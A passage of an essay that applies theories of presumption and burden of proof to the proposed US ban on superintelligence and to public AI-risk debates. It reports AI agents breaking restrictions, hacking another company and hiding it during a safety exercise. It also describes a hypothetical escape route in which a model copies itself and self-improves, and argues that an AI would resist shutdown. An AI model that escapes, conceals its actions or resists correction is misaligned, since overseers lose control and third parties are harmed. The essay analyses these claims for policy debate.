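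The ban on superintelligence is harder to classify. It would keep the world as it is, without superintelligence, much as the reformers left infant baptism alone, but it would also interrupt an existing industry. Whately's rule protects existing institutions, but it is unclear whether it also protects what they are trying to bring about. It would be odd if it did, since a construction company that has existed for fifty years still has to justify a new dam to the people whose valley it would flood. On this reading, a developer has the presumption for the products it already sells but bears the burden of proof for superintelligence. The developer can reply that building the next model has always been its business, and that superintelligence is only several models further on.

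The result also depends on how superintelligence is defined. The background text to the Statement describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Sanders and Casar include any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's best models arguably meet this second definition already, in which case this part of the bill is an alteration too.

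The ban on systems with "precursor" traits has the same problem, and three of Whately's smaller presumptions count against it. He presumes that people are innocent until proven guilty, that they have a right to the property they possess, and that a book is harmless until someone proves something against it. The presumption about books is the most useful here, because a new book has no history of safe use, yet Whately still thinks it a hardship to make its author prove that there is no ground for complaint. According to Reason, the bill would forbid even possessing a system with a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and would punish reckless as well as intentional violations. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. Its supporters would have fewer alterations to defend, although Reason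 points out that the current bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

Unlike a book, however, an AI system can act by itself. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites a July incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that this happened during a safety exercise, and that the agents hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find answers for their assignment and tried to hide what they were doing. This evidence of harm that AI has already done partly answers the complaint that the bill punishes AI for what it might do.

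The incident also meets the first half of Whately's requirement, an "actual inconvenience". The second half, the possibility of a change for the better, needs a separate argument for each provision. The incident is a good reason for rules on containment, since better containment might have prevented it, and a fair reason for a pause while an agency writes such rules. It is a weaker reason for a permanent ban on superintelligence, because the agents involved were not superintelligent. A supporter of the ban would also have to argue that failures of control will get worse as systems become more capable, and that no rule short of a ban would keep up.

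The sponsors also say that the bill holds companies "to their words". Sanders's office quotes Meta as saying last year that it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology outran their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic promised something similar in 2023. *Whately on Arguments Involving Authority* (Hansen 2006) examines Whately's view that an argument from a person's own principles or conduct can fairly establish that *he* is bound to accept a conclusion, but is a fallacy when presented as proof that the conclusion is true. If OpenAI's technology has outrun its safeguards, OpenAI cannot consistently object to a pause on principle. A small company that promised nothing can still object, as can a citizen who expects the next model to help treat her illness. Similarly, Russell's remark that the warning of extinction comes from the developers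 is a strong reply to a developer, but it does not show anyone else that the warning is correct.

### The presumption against restriction

Whately introduces his presumption against restriction as a *counter-presumption*, a presumption that rebuts another and returns the burden of proof to the other side. In his example, someone proposes removing a restriction, and an opponent objects that there is a presumption against every change. The proposer doesn't have to identify any particular harm the restriction does. He can reply that restrictions are evils in themselves, so this one should be removed unless its defenders can show that it is "necessary for prevention of some greater evil".

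Whately's speaker uses this reply to change the law, but an AI company can use it to keep the law as it is. If the status quo is the AI industry, the ban is both a change and a restriction, so both presumptions favour the company and the campaigners have the burden of proof. If the status quo is a society without superintelligence, the presumption against change favours the campaigners, but the company can shift the burden to them by invoking the presumption against restriction and asking them to prove that a ban is necessary.

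Modern defenders of innovation have made this into a general policy. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues for "permissionless innovation", under which people are free to try new technologies by default and anyone who wants to stop them must make a compelling case that serious harm would follow. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a related principle to AI. They argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too poorly grounded to justify such limits. Their principle is more demanding than Thierer's because a campaigner's argument must not only be compelling but also be one that people with quite different views of AI could not reasonably reject.

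Campaigners can answer that restricting a dangerous act needs no special justification, because the presumption in favour of freedom covers how people run their own affairs, not acts that expose everyone else to a risk of death. Mowshowitz reads the Statement in roughly this way. If an action has a substantial chance of being the immediate cause of superintelligence, he argues, then under present conditions "we shouldn't let you do that", at least until whoever wants to do it makes a strong case.

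This reply works well for acts that everyone agrees are dangerous. A drunk driver can't demand that the police prove he would have hit somebody. But people know from long experience what drunk drivers do, while the two sides disagree about whether superintelligence is dangerous. The reply may therefore lighten the campaigners' burden, but it doesn't remove it. They still have to show that building superintelligence is dangerous, though they need only show a serious risk.

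How much lighter the burden becomes depends on what Whately means by "necessary for prevention of some greater evil". Suppose that a restriction would reduce society's welfare by 1 unit, and that without it there is a 5% chance of losing 100 units. The restriction's defenders couldn't prove that the larger loss would happen, because it probably wouldn't, but they could show that the expected loss of 5 units is greater than 1. Whately doesn't say which of these they have to show. Russell needs the second to be enough, since he speaks of a "significant chance" of extinction and not of a certainty.

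Even on the second reading, a ban is necessary only if no milder measure would be enough. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". He accepts that superintelligence threatens a greater evil but doubts that a ban is needed to prevent it. A campaigner who argued only that superintelligence is dangerous would not have addressed his objection.

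The policy analyst Dean Ball raised a different objection to the Statement, which Mowshowitz discusses. Ball said he would have kept quiet if it had declared that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He worried about a prohibition that would last until someone proves superintelligence safe, because he couldn't see how existing research would continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who had assumed its drafters added the condition as a compromise to please people like Ball.

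Ball's worry is serious for a theory of presumption. Whately's presumptions stand only until someone gives a sufficient reason against them. If the evidence that superintelligence can be safe has to come from experiments on very advanced systems, and the prohibition covers those experiments, then nobody can produce such a reason, and the presumption can't be rebutted in practice. Mowshowitz's narrow reading avoids most of this problem, because it would leave researchers free to study any system that is not likely to bring about superintelligence. He also doubts that anyone can *prove* a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. The Statement requires more, a consensus that development *will* be safe. At least for superintelligence, Sanders and Casar avoid Ball's problem in the way he said he would have preferred, because their bill would ban it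 permanently. No evidence of safety would lift that ban, so it places no burden of proof on developers, who would instead have to persuade a later Congress to repeal it.

Ball also argued that only a global organisation with enormous power could enforce a prohibition, and that this would be worse. Mowshowitz replied that if those are the only two options, Ball should say whether he wants people to build superintelligence as soon as they can, which "does not feel like a nice policy to sign" either. Whately would have sympathised with this reply, since he warns against examining every objection to one side before hearing the case for it. He quotes Samuel Johnson's remark that there are objections to a plenum (a universe with no empty space) and objections to a vacuum, "but one of them must be true". Listing only the faults of a ban, or only the dangers of superintelligence, doesn't show which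 option is better.

### The authority of experts

Much of the Statement's force comes from its signatories. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with Nobel laureates, a retired admiral, the political strategist Steve Bannon, the actor Stephen Fry and Prince Harry. In the 1846 edition of *Elements of Rhetoric*, Whately added a discussion of when to defer to such people. Hansen reports that he allowed a presumption in favour of the most eminent people on questions in their own field, such as physicians on medicine. There is therefore a presumption in favour of Bengio's opinion on whether anyone can control a superintelligence, but not Prince Harry's. The other signatories are better evidence for the Statement's second condition, public buy-in, which concerns computer scientists no more than anyone else.

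Whately then takes most of this presumption away. He thinks experts tend to resent anyone who reveals something they didn't know, especially if it would supersede what they have learned and taught. He also thinks they are biased towards whatever displays their superiority over "the uninitiated". Godden and Walton quote his conclusion that this counter-presumption "has often as much weight as the other, and sometimes more".

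Superintelligence would supersede what every expert has learned, so experts have a motive to dislike it. The researchers building it have a motive to favor it, because success would make them the most important scientists alive. Those who warn against it also gain importance, particularly if a ban could end only with their agreement. Whately's suspicion thus applies to the Statement's signatories, to the developers who didn't sign, and to any future consensus of scientists that superintelligence had become safe.

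Hansen finds this result perplexing because Whately never explains how an expert might answer the suspicion, so the burden of proof seems always to rest with experts and the presumption to favour whoever questions them. Hansen's more charitable reading is that Whately was beginning to list the conditions for trusting an expert, including that the opinion is not driven by self-interest or vanity. A legislator can check for these motives. Hinton and Bengio made their names in the field they now want to restrict, which counts in favour of their sincerity. A company that warns about its own technology is also speaking against its commercial interest, although a cynic could say that the warning promotes the product by suggesting it might be powerful enough to end the world.

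### Three critics

Alfred Sidgwick thought that Whately's rules needed an authority to enforce them. Godden and Walton infer that the rules also fail where several institutions compete and take different positions. In this dispute, an AI company, a safety regulator and an elected legislature could each claim the presumption against the other two, since all three are existing institutions. Sidgwick also suspected that in everyday argument, a presumption for existing policies and beliefs might be no more than an appeal to popularity. That objection could be made to using the poll to support the Statement.

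In place of presumptions, Sidgwick suggested that the proof an assertion needs depends on how likely the speaker is to be mistaken, how likely he is to be lying, and how much the assertion matters. These are sensible criteria, and they take account of evidence, which Whately had left out. But "superintelligence will probably kill everyone" and "superintelligence will be safe" are both claims about something nobody has observed, and both matter enormously. The companies have more money at stake, which might justify closer scrutiny of what they say. Otherwise, both sides would need a great deal of proof under Sidgwick's criteria, which don't determine who loses if neither side can provide it.

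The other two critics doubt that people still share Whately's respect for what exists. Richard Gaskins argued in *Burdens of Proof in Modern Discourse* (1992) that people in public debate had come to presume that institutions fail, so institutions must defend themselves against their critics. Sanders argues in this spirit when he says that the future of humanity can't be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". But the government is also an institution, and Reason's sarcasm about the new department and Ball's fear of a global enforcer come from the same kind of distrust. If institutions in general have lost the presumption, the companies must show that they can be trusted with superintelligence, and the ban's sponsors have to justify trusting a federal agency with the power to stop them.

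G. Thomas Goodnight, a scholar of rhetoric, argued in 1980 that a liberal presumption in favour of change exists alongside Whately's conservative one, and that a person's political outlook affects which of them seems natural. This explains much about how people talk past each other, but it doesn't settle which side has the presumption here, because the developers want to transform the economy and Sanders and Casar want to transform the law. Someone with a liberal presumption would have to decide which of these changes deserved it, and a conservative faces the same kind of problem.

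### Ranking the presumptions

Whately admits that presumptions differ in strength, but he offers no scale for comparing them. He says that "a moderate portion of common-sense" will enable anyone who attends to the question to see which side has the presumption. Godden and Walton conclude that common sense is also all he offers for deciding which of two presumptions defeats the other. That may have been enough when he wrote for readers who shared most of his assumptions. In the dispute over superintelligence, Russell thinks it common sense that a technology its own makers call potentially lethal must meet safety requirements first, while Thierer thinks it common sense that people may build things until someone shows a good reason to stop them.

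Whately's reasons for the two presumptions suggest that the one against restriction is stronger than the one against change. He says a change is "not a good in itself" but calls a restriction "in itself an evil", and an evil needs more justification than something neutral. In his own example, the presumption against restriction does prevail. If this were a general rule, supporters of the ban would bear the burden of proof even if superintelligence were the change and its absence the status quo.

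Whately did not treat every restriction this way. He thought there was a presumption that Christians should obey the prohibitions of Christ and the apostles, so for him the source of a restriction could matter more than its being a restriction. The hint also depends on regarding superintelligence as a neutral change, which its critics deny. The background text to the Statement lists "losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control" among the concerns. If superintelligence would take those things away from people who never agreed to it, then building it is also a restriction, and a larger one than a ban on a few companies. Developers would dispute that forecast. But a presumption is supposed to settle which side has to speak first, and the two sides cannot apply this one until they agree about what superintelligence would do.

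## Rescher's presumption for the normal course of things and the charge of extraordinary claims

Whately's presumption for prevailing opinion protects a belief because people hold it, whether or not the evidence supports it. The American philosopher Nicholas Rescher tied presumption more closely to evidence. In *Dialectics* (1977), he gives the presumption to the most plausible of the rival claims, judged largely by how well each fits with what people already accept. If this works, it provides a way to choose between two conflicting presumptions, which Whately lacked.

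### Plausibility and the two burdens

Under Rescher's definition of presumption, which Godden and Walton quote, people should accept how things "as a rule" stand unless there are specific signs that this case is different. A traveller may presume that the trains are running, for example, but not if a notice at the station announces a strike. The most general presumption favours the usual, normal or customary course of things. Rescher calls this "the cognitive status quo", in a passage quoted by van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2001) in *Strategic Maneuvering with the Burden of Proof*. He also counts the authority of a source towards a claim's plausibility, and lets the parties to a formal disputation set presumptions by agreement.

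Some presumptions need no evidence in advance. Rescher later compared them to "innocent until proven guilty". An everyday example might be trusting one's eyes without first proving that they work. *Presumption and the Practices of Tentative Cognition* (2006) extends the idea from law and debate to inquiry in general, on the grounds that nobody can investigate anything without provisionally accepting many other things.

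Rescher also separates two burdens of proof. Whoever starts a dispute by asserting something must support it with argument, as the accusing side had to in Roman law. Once they have given reasons weighty enough to stand for the time being, which lawyers call a *prima facie* case, the other side must reply. This second burden can pass back and forth for as long as the argument lasts. Suppose a critic says that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. She has the first burden, and she might meet it with a test in which the model gave useful instructions. The developer must then answer, perhaps by showing that the same instructions are in any university library, and the critic must reply in turn.

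### Andreessen's extraordinary claims

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, thinks that warnings of AI catastrophe don't amount to even a *prima facie* case. *Why They Disagree* breaks the argument he made on the Lex Fridman podcast in 2023 into numbered premises, one of which is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof.

This maxim adds a high standard of proof to Rescher's presumption, and Bayes' rule shows why that is sensible. Under the rule, the odds on a claim after some evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To reach even odds, a claim that starts at 0.1% needs a likelihood ratio of 999, while one that starts at 10% needs only 9. So the maxim is right about claims that start out very improbable, but we can't tell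 from it which claims those are.

The reconstruction leaves the same gap. Its researchers had two language models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, summarise what each guest said about AI, and a third, GPT-4.1, merge the summaries. The first two models then separately divided the merged summary into conclusions and premises, and GPT-4.1 chose between their versions or combined them. The models labelled each premise explicit or implicit, and added implicit premises where the argument would otherwise be incoherent. They labelled the maxim explicit, but labelled as implicit the premise that applies it to AI, which is that claims about AI destroying humanity are extraordinary.

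Andreessen therefore stated the rule, and the models added that it applies to these claims. He would probably accept their addition, since the maxim has no other obvious use in his argument. But the reconstruction contains no separate support for the premise that the claims are extraordinary, which his opponents reject. Two doctoral students checked a sample of the models' work and accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation, up from 98 of 109 in an earlier round. They worked from the summaries, however, so they would not have noticed if a summary had misreported the podcast.

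In the reconstruction, Andreessen also objects that arguments for AI catastrophe make no testable predictions, and that they are self-contradictory, since they involve a machine capable enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or blind rule-following could derail it. The second objection has a well-known answer, which Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) illustrate in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. His wish was granted exactly, but he had asked for the wrong thing. A machine could likewise be very good at pursuing a goal that its makers had specified badly.

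*Why They Disagree* also compares Andreessen's argument with the one Eliezer Yudkowsky gave on the same podcast a few months earlier. In Yudkowsky's account, companies train their models on computers connected to the internet, so a model that could find security flaws could escape through one, copy itself to machines nobody was watching closely, and improve itself there until it could kill everyone. The paper then uses its models to test whether each disagreement between the two men would disappear if they settled another one. By that test, their disagreement over whether extinction is an extraordinary idea depends on whether Yudkowsky's account of the escape is coherent.

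If the models are right about this, Andreessen can't use the maxim to avoid discussing the escape. In Rescher's terms, Yudkowsky took on the first burden when he made his claim, and his account of the escape is an attempt to meet it. Andreessen must either answer the account or show that it is too weak to need an answer, and calling its conclusion extraordinary does neither. The account has weak points, especially the last step, from an escaped model to one that can kill everybody. The earlier steps look less speculative since the July incident in which OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and broke into another company's systems.

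### The same rule from the other side

No machine has ever outperformed humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, so superintelligence would itself depart from the normal course of things. Everything people have controlled, from horses to nuclear reactors, has been much worse than people at planning, persuading and noticing what others are doing. Under Rescher's presumption, someone who expects people to keep control of a superintelligence is therefore making the unusual claim.

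Swoboda and colleagues give the main reason to doubt that they would. An agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it continues to exist, has more resources and keeps the same goal. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would therefore tend to resist being switched off or altered, and it could probably anticipate whatever its makers tried. They also quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". But Mitchell added that she didn't believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. That is also a prediction about a machine nobody has seen, so Rescher's first burden applies to it.

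The two applications of the rule can both be correct because they compare different claims. Rescher distinguishes plausibility from probability, but invented probabilities can help illustrate the point. Suppose someone sees a 40% chance that nobody builds superintelligence this century, a 25% chance that people build it and keep control, and a 35% chance that they build it and lose control. If the dispute is about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, "no" is more plausible, at 65%. If it is about whether people could control a superintelligence once they built it, "no" is again more plausible, at 35/60 or about 58%. On the same estimates, then, Andreessen has the presumption on the first question and Yudkowsky has it on the second.

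For some decisions it is clear which question matters. A regulator deciding whether to license the building of a superintelligence should ask the second question, because the possibility that nobody will manage to build one is no reason to let a company try. A sceptic who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can fairly call the catastrophe extraordinary. A developer who tells investors that superintelligence is a few years away can't call it extraordinary on that ground, because he already accepts the strangest part of the claim, that superintelligence will be built, and disputes only what would happen afterwards.

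The 58% is only an assumption, and someone who put the chance of losing control at 5% would give the presumption to the developer on both questions. People who have never seen a superintelligence usually get such a number by comparing AI with something else.

### Three reference classes

A *reference class* is a set of past cases that people use to judge a new one. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This is good advice for an insurer, who can look up the accident rate for drivers of a given age in a given town. There are no past cases of superintelligence, so people have to use a wider class, and they disagree about which one.

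**Past technologies.** The computer scientist Yann LeCun compares AI to the turbojet. In the reconstruction of his podcast interview in *Why They Disagree*, he says that engineers refined turbojets over decades without starting from a general theory of turbojet safety, and that a better turbojet is a safer one. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually too, with people adding safeguards along the way. Narayanan and Kapoor also treat AI as a normal technology, though they stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

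This class has the most cases, and it is the natural choice for most of today's AI products. It gives a low but not negligible estimate of the risk of extinction. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet, puts the probability at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *s* occurrences in *n* trials. With a hundred major inventions and no extinctions, the chance that the next invention causes extinction is 1/102, or about 1%. This estimate may be too low, because no one would have survived to record an invention that killed everyone.

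The bigger difficulty is the one Bensinger and colleagues raised about the first critical try. Engineers can learn from a jet engine that explodes, but Yampolskiy argues in a podcast interview that extinction would leave no second chance. The comparison with jet engines works if early failures are small enough to learn from, which is more likely if LeCun is right that progress will be gradual. But the comparison then depends on his forecast of gradual progress, so he needs other evidence for that forecast.

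**Past technology panics.** In 2008 some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. In 1968 Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. If warnings about AI are like these, Andreessen is right to demand a lot of proof.

But people only call a warning a panic if they think it was wrong, so this class consists of false alarms by definition. The fair comparison is with all serious warnings about technology, including the correct ones. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland correctly warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Other warnings are hard to classify. Programmers spent years repairing old software before the year 2000, so the small number of failures that January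 doesn't show that there was nothing to worry about.

No warning of *extinction* has ever come true, as a sceptic can reasonably point out, but that would be so however dangerous the world was, because nobody would be left to count one that had. The record of false alarms is better evidence of how far to trust the people who give warnings. The physicists who understood the collider best did not fear it, because cosmic rays had been producing more energetic collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years. Some of the leading experts on AI, however, are among those giving the warning, and nobody has found a natural experiment that is as reassuring about AI as cosmic rays were about the collider.

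One reference class is encounters between unequal intelligences. Scott Alexander counted human ancestors and their more intelligent successors, and put the base rate of extinction close to 100%. One could add the many large animals that died out after humans reached their continents. In these cases one side can outthink the other, which is what worries people about superintelligence.

The cases differ from AI in other ways. Early humans evolved to compete for food and territory, and LeCun argues that the desire to dominate is hardwired into social species, whereas engineers have no good reason to build it into a machine. The argument that almost any goal gives a reason to acquire resources is meant to answer him, since it doesn't depend on such a desire. It might be correct, but it is a theory about how machines would behave, and the fossils aren't evidence for it. Neanderthals also didn't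 design *Homo sapiens* or test early versions of it. Many less intelligent species, such as rats and crows, have benefited from living near people.

None of the three classes is clearly the right one, but a person can combine them. Suppose someone gives 60% of the weight to past technologies, 30% to past warnings and 10% to unequal intelligences, and these classes imply extinction risks of 1%, 1% and 50% respectively. The weighted average is 0.6% + 0.3% + 5%, or about 6%. Someone who thinks the comparison with Neanderthals is probably misguided can therefore get most of their estimate from it. Extinction is still improbable at 6%, but the claim requires less extraordinary evidence. A likelihood ratio of about 16 would make extinction as likely as not, compared with 99 if they had considered only past technologies.

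### Forecasts of ordinary progress

Recent AI forecasts test how well people judge the normal course of things. In October, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) compared 18 months of progress with what forecasters had expected. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much.

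Mathematics surprised people most. In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult benchmark, by the end of 2026. Models had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted this. The AI critic Gary Marcus made Andreessen's kind of objection, calling Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy", but little more than a year later it looked right.

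Todd's explanation of his own errors suggests that "the usual course of things" was ambiguous even for people looking at the same graph, because they still had to decide which past trend to extend and how to measure it. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would continue or progress would return to the older one, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the two. He also misjudged what steady progress would look like on a benchmark. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, the equivalent of a rise from 2% to 4% is a rise from 10% to 20%, not to 12%.

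A forecast of rapid progress no longer deserves to be called extraordinary merely because it is rapid. This weakens one reason for dismissing catastrophe, that superintelligence is too remote to matter. In the invented example, suppose Todd's results persuade someone to lower the chance that nobody builds superintelligence this century from 40% to 20%. If they don't change their estimate of how likely we are to lose control of superintelligence once it is built, the chance of building it and losing control rises from 35% to about 47%.

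All of that increase comes from the chance that somebody builds superintelligence. Todd scored forecasts about benchmarks, revenue and the length of tasks that models can do, none of which measures whether people could control what they had built. Models getting better at mathematics gives a person who thought the chance of losing control was 1% no reason to change that figure. Faster progress might leave less time for safety research, which is a reason to raise the figure, but that is a separate argument that Todd's scores don't establish.

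His results are also partly consistent with a presumption for the normal course of things. Most forecasters said that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and they were right. Several of the errors about capabilities had a common cause, the faster trend after 2024, so they are not independent reasons to distrust forecasters.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades a different set of forecasts, the loudest public predictions about AI. Four of the five it had settled by early September were misses, including Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete. These results are compatible with Todd's, because the Ledger counts a prediction that comes true late as a miss, and Todd found that what company leaders expected within six months tended to take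 six to 18 months. But Hinton's miss matters for Rescher's theory, which treats a source's authority as a reason to find a claim plausible. Hinton has more authority on how neural networks learn than on when they will replace a profession.

### The pragma-dialectical objection

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser make two objections to Rescher. The first is that, in practice, people often disagree about what the status quo is. The second is that a theory based on plausibility covers only some arguments, because people argue about policies and moral questions as well as about what is true or plausible.

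The second objection is correct, but Rescher's theory can still help with policy. A proposal to ban superintelligence depends on factual claims about how dangerous it is and whether a ban would work, and his rules apply to these claims. A legislator can't use the rules to decide how much danger is too much, which is a matter for practical presumptions.

Rescher's best reply to the first objection is that people can apply his test to disagreements about the status quo too, by asking which account of the usual course fits better with everything else they accept. This rules out some answers. Todd's scoring makes it implausible that AI normally improves slowly, and the cases of Molina and Rowland make it hard to maintain that warnings about technology are normally false. But the test can't decide between LeCun's comparison to turbojets and Alexander's comparison to extinct ancestors, because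 each fits something that nearly everyone accepts. Technologies usually become safer with use, and more intelligent species have often displaced their rivals.

Rescher also thought that an argument needs common ground to determine what counts as evidence, and that someone should set this ground impartially. A court does this for the parties before it. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser would leave it to the parties, which is more realistic for a podcast, but then LeCun and Yampolskiy have a shared starting point only if they can agree on one.

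He could add that his presumptions are provisional, so it shouldn't matter much who gets one at the start. If a presumption is misplaced, the other side produces evidence, the burden of proof shifts, and the mistake is corrected. This is a good defence of using presumptions in research, where a mistake usually just wastes some time. It is less convincing when a company acts on the presumption before the evidence is in, because, as Baum argues, the proof could come too late.

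## Pragma-dialectics and the order of defence in the 2023 Munk Debate

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser let the parties choose their own common ground because they regard the burden of proof as purely procedural. In pragma-dialectics, which Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst began to develop in Amsterdam in the 1970s and 1980s, a burden of proof is a task that someone has to do for the parties to resolve their difference of opinion. Who has to do it doesn't depend on which claim is more plausible or which institution is older. If this approach works, two people who disagree completely about the dangers of AI could still agree on which of them should argue first.

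### The duty to defend a standpoint

The basic rule is that anyone who advances a standpoint must defend it if asked to, so both parties to a mixed dispute have a claim to defend. Neither can do so just by pointing out that the other has failed. Feteris (2010) explains in *The allocation of the burden of proof in mixed disputes* that a party's failure to defend its standpoint does not make the opposite standpoint right. Inferring that it does is the fallacy of *argumentum ad ignorantiam*, the argument from ignorance. It would be fallacious to conclude that a model is safe because a critic cannot show that it is dangerous, or that it is dangerous because its developer cannot show that it is safe.

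The duty to defend a standpoint lasts until the party has defended it successfully or withdrawn it. Rescher and Walton think that the burden of proof passes to the other side once someone has made a reasonable first case, but van Eemeren and Houtlosser think that only the *initiative* passes. On their view, if a critic produces a test in which a model gave instructions for making a biological weapon, the developer speaks next, but the critic must still answer whatever the developer says about the test.

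So in a mixed dispute the parties have only the order of defence to settle. One proposal is that, in fairness, the party with the easier defence should go first, since it can be very hard to prove that something did not happen or does not exist. Under this rule the critics of AI would probably start, because they need to describe only one convincing route to disaster, while a developer would have to rule out every route. But the critics could reply that the developers have most of the evidence. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser concede that the parties can use this principle of fairness only if they agree on how to apply it.

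### Returning a challenge

People in a mixed dispute often prefer to hear the other side first. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser describe the moves they may then make in seven turns. Suppose a critic says that nobody could control a superintelligence, and an engineer says that people could. The critic challenges the engineer to defend his claim (turn 1). He declines (turn 2), she asks why (turn 3), and he replies by challenging her to defend hers (turn 4). She can agree to begin or refuse (turn 5), and if she refuses, he can ask why (turn 6). At turn 7 she may not return the challenge, because she already made it at turn 1, but she may propose that they discuss who should go first.

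The order of defence therefore becomes an issue only after someone has returned a challenge, and it is up to the original challenger to raise it. This is a sensible way to stop what the commenter on Astral Codex Ten called "null hypothesis football", in which each side keeps telling the other to prove its case. Many public arguments about AI never reach turn 7, because the parties write separate articles and nobody can hold them to the sequence.

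The seven turns show when the parties should discuss the order of defence, but not which order they should choose. For that, van Eemeren and Houtlosser borrow the *burden of initiative* from the logician Charles Hamblin. This is the duty to defend one's standpoint at this point in the discussion, which a person may not have yet even if they must defend it later.

### The vase and the train

Two short dialogues illustrate who should have the burden of initiative. In one, a speaker accuses the other person of dropping her purple vase. When he denies it, she tells him to convince her that he didn't. In the other, a speaker says that Jan is leaving for Warsaw tomorrow at ten. The listener asks whether that is so, the speaker replies "Yes, isn't it?", and the listener says that as far as he knows the train leaves at odd-numbered hours. Both disputes are mixed, and in both the first speaker leaves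 it to the other to argue first. This seems unfair in the vase dialogue but not in the train dialogue.

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser explain the difference by what the two people could take for granted. Normally we may assume that what someone tells us is acceptable, just as we assume that a driver approaching a red light will stop. The assumption holds as long as the remark fits the *pragmatic status quo*, the set of premises that the people involved share, openly or tacitly. Rescher's cognitive status quo instead concerns what is generally known or believed on good grounds. Telling a friend when a train leaves fits what the two of them already accept, so a friend who objects should give his reason first, and then the speaker has to defend the claim that it leaves at ten. A friend accused of breaking a vase thought they both accepted that he had done nothing wrong. The accusation upsets that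 premise, so the accuser should defend it first.

A proposal can have the same effect as an accusation, because it would change what the other person expected to happen. By this reasoning, a campaigner who proposes a ban on superintelligence should speak first about it, as should a company that asks a town to accept a new data centre.

The remark "AI could wipe us out" might resemble either dialogue. If a woman says it to a friend who has been reading the same alarming news stories, it is like the remark about the train, and a friend who disagrees should explain why. If she says it to Yann LeCun, who has spent his career building AI, it is more like the accusation about the vase, and she should defend it first. The theory gives a definite answer about who should argue first in each conversation, but that answer depends on the listener, even though her evidence is the same.

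### The debate in Toronto

LeCun heard a version of this remark in Toronto on 22 June 2023, at a debate where the audience could vote on the motion. According to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), the motion was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for it, and Melanie Mitchell and LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued against it.

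Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the final votes by email. Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong by a supporter of the motion, initially reported a final result of 61% to 39%. A commenter later added the official tally of 64% to 36%.

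Munk Debates gave the win to LeCun and Mitchell for a swing of three percentage points, which is weak evidence that they persuaded anyone. Nobody outside the organisation seems to know how many people replied to the email. If 500 did, the margin of error on the final figure would be about four points even for a random sample. The sample may not have been random, since people with strong feelings are more likely to answer an email the next day.

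The scoring rule is also a rule about the burden of proof. If the side with most of the final vote had won, Bengio and Tegmark would have won easily, and opponents of the motion would have had to convert at least 17% of the audience to draw level. The organisers counted the swing instead, which made the audience's existing opinion the baseline and gave neither side an advantage from it, so the result would have been a draw if nobody had changed their mind.

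### What each speaker asserted

Bengio and Tegmark had a standpoint to defend. In interviews that The Hub (2023) recorded just before the debate, Tegmark described three ways in which AI could wipe people out. An AI might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with ours, a malicious person might use an obedient AI to kill as many people as possible, or companies, armies and governments might hand over their decisions to machines to avoid losing to rivals that had done so. Bengio relied on the argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself. He asked, "can we take a chance?", and didn't know whether dangerous systems were three years away or thirty.

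It is less clear whether LeCun and Mitchell also had a standpoint, since a person can vote against a motion simply because nobody has established it. If they only doubted the motion, the pragma-dialectical rule would have allowed them to do nothing but ask questions throughout the debate.

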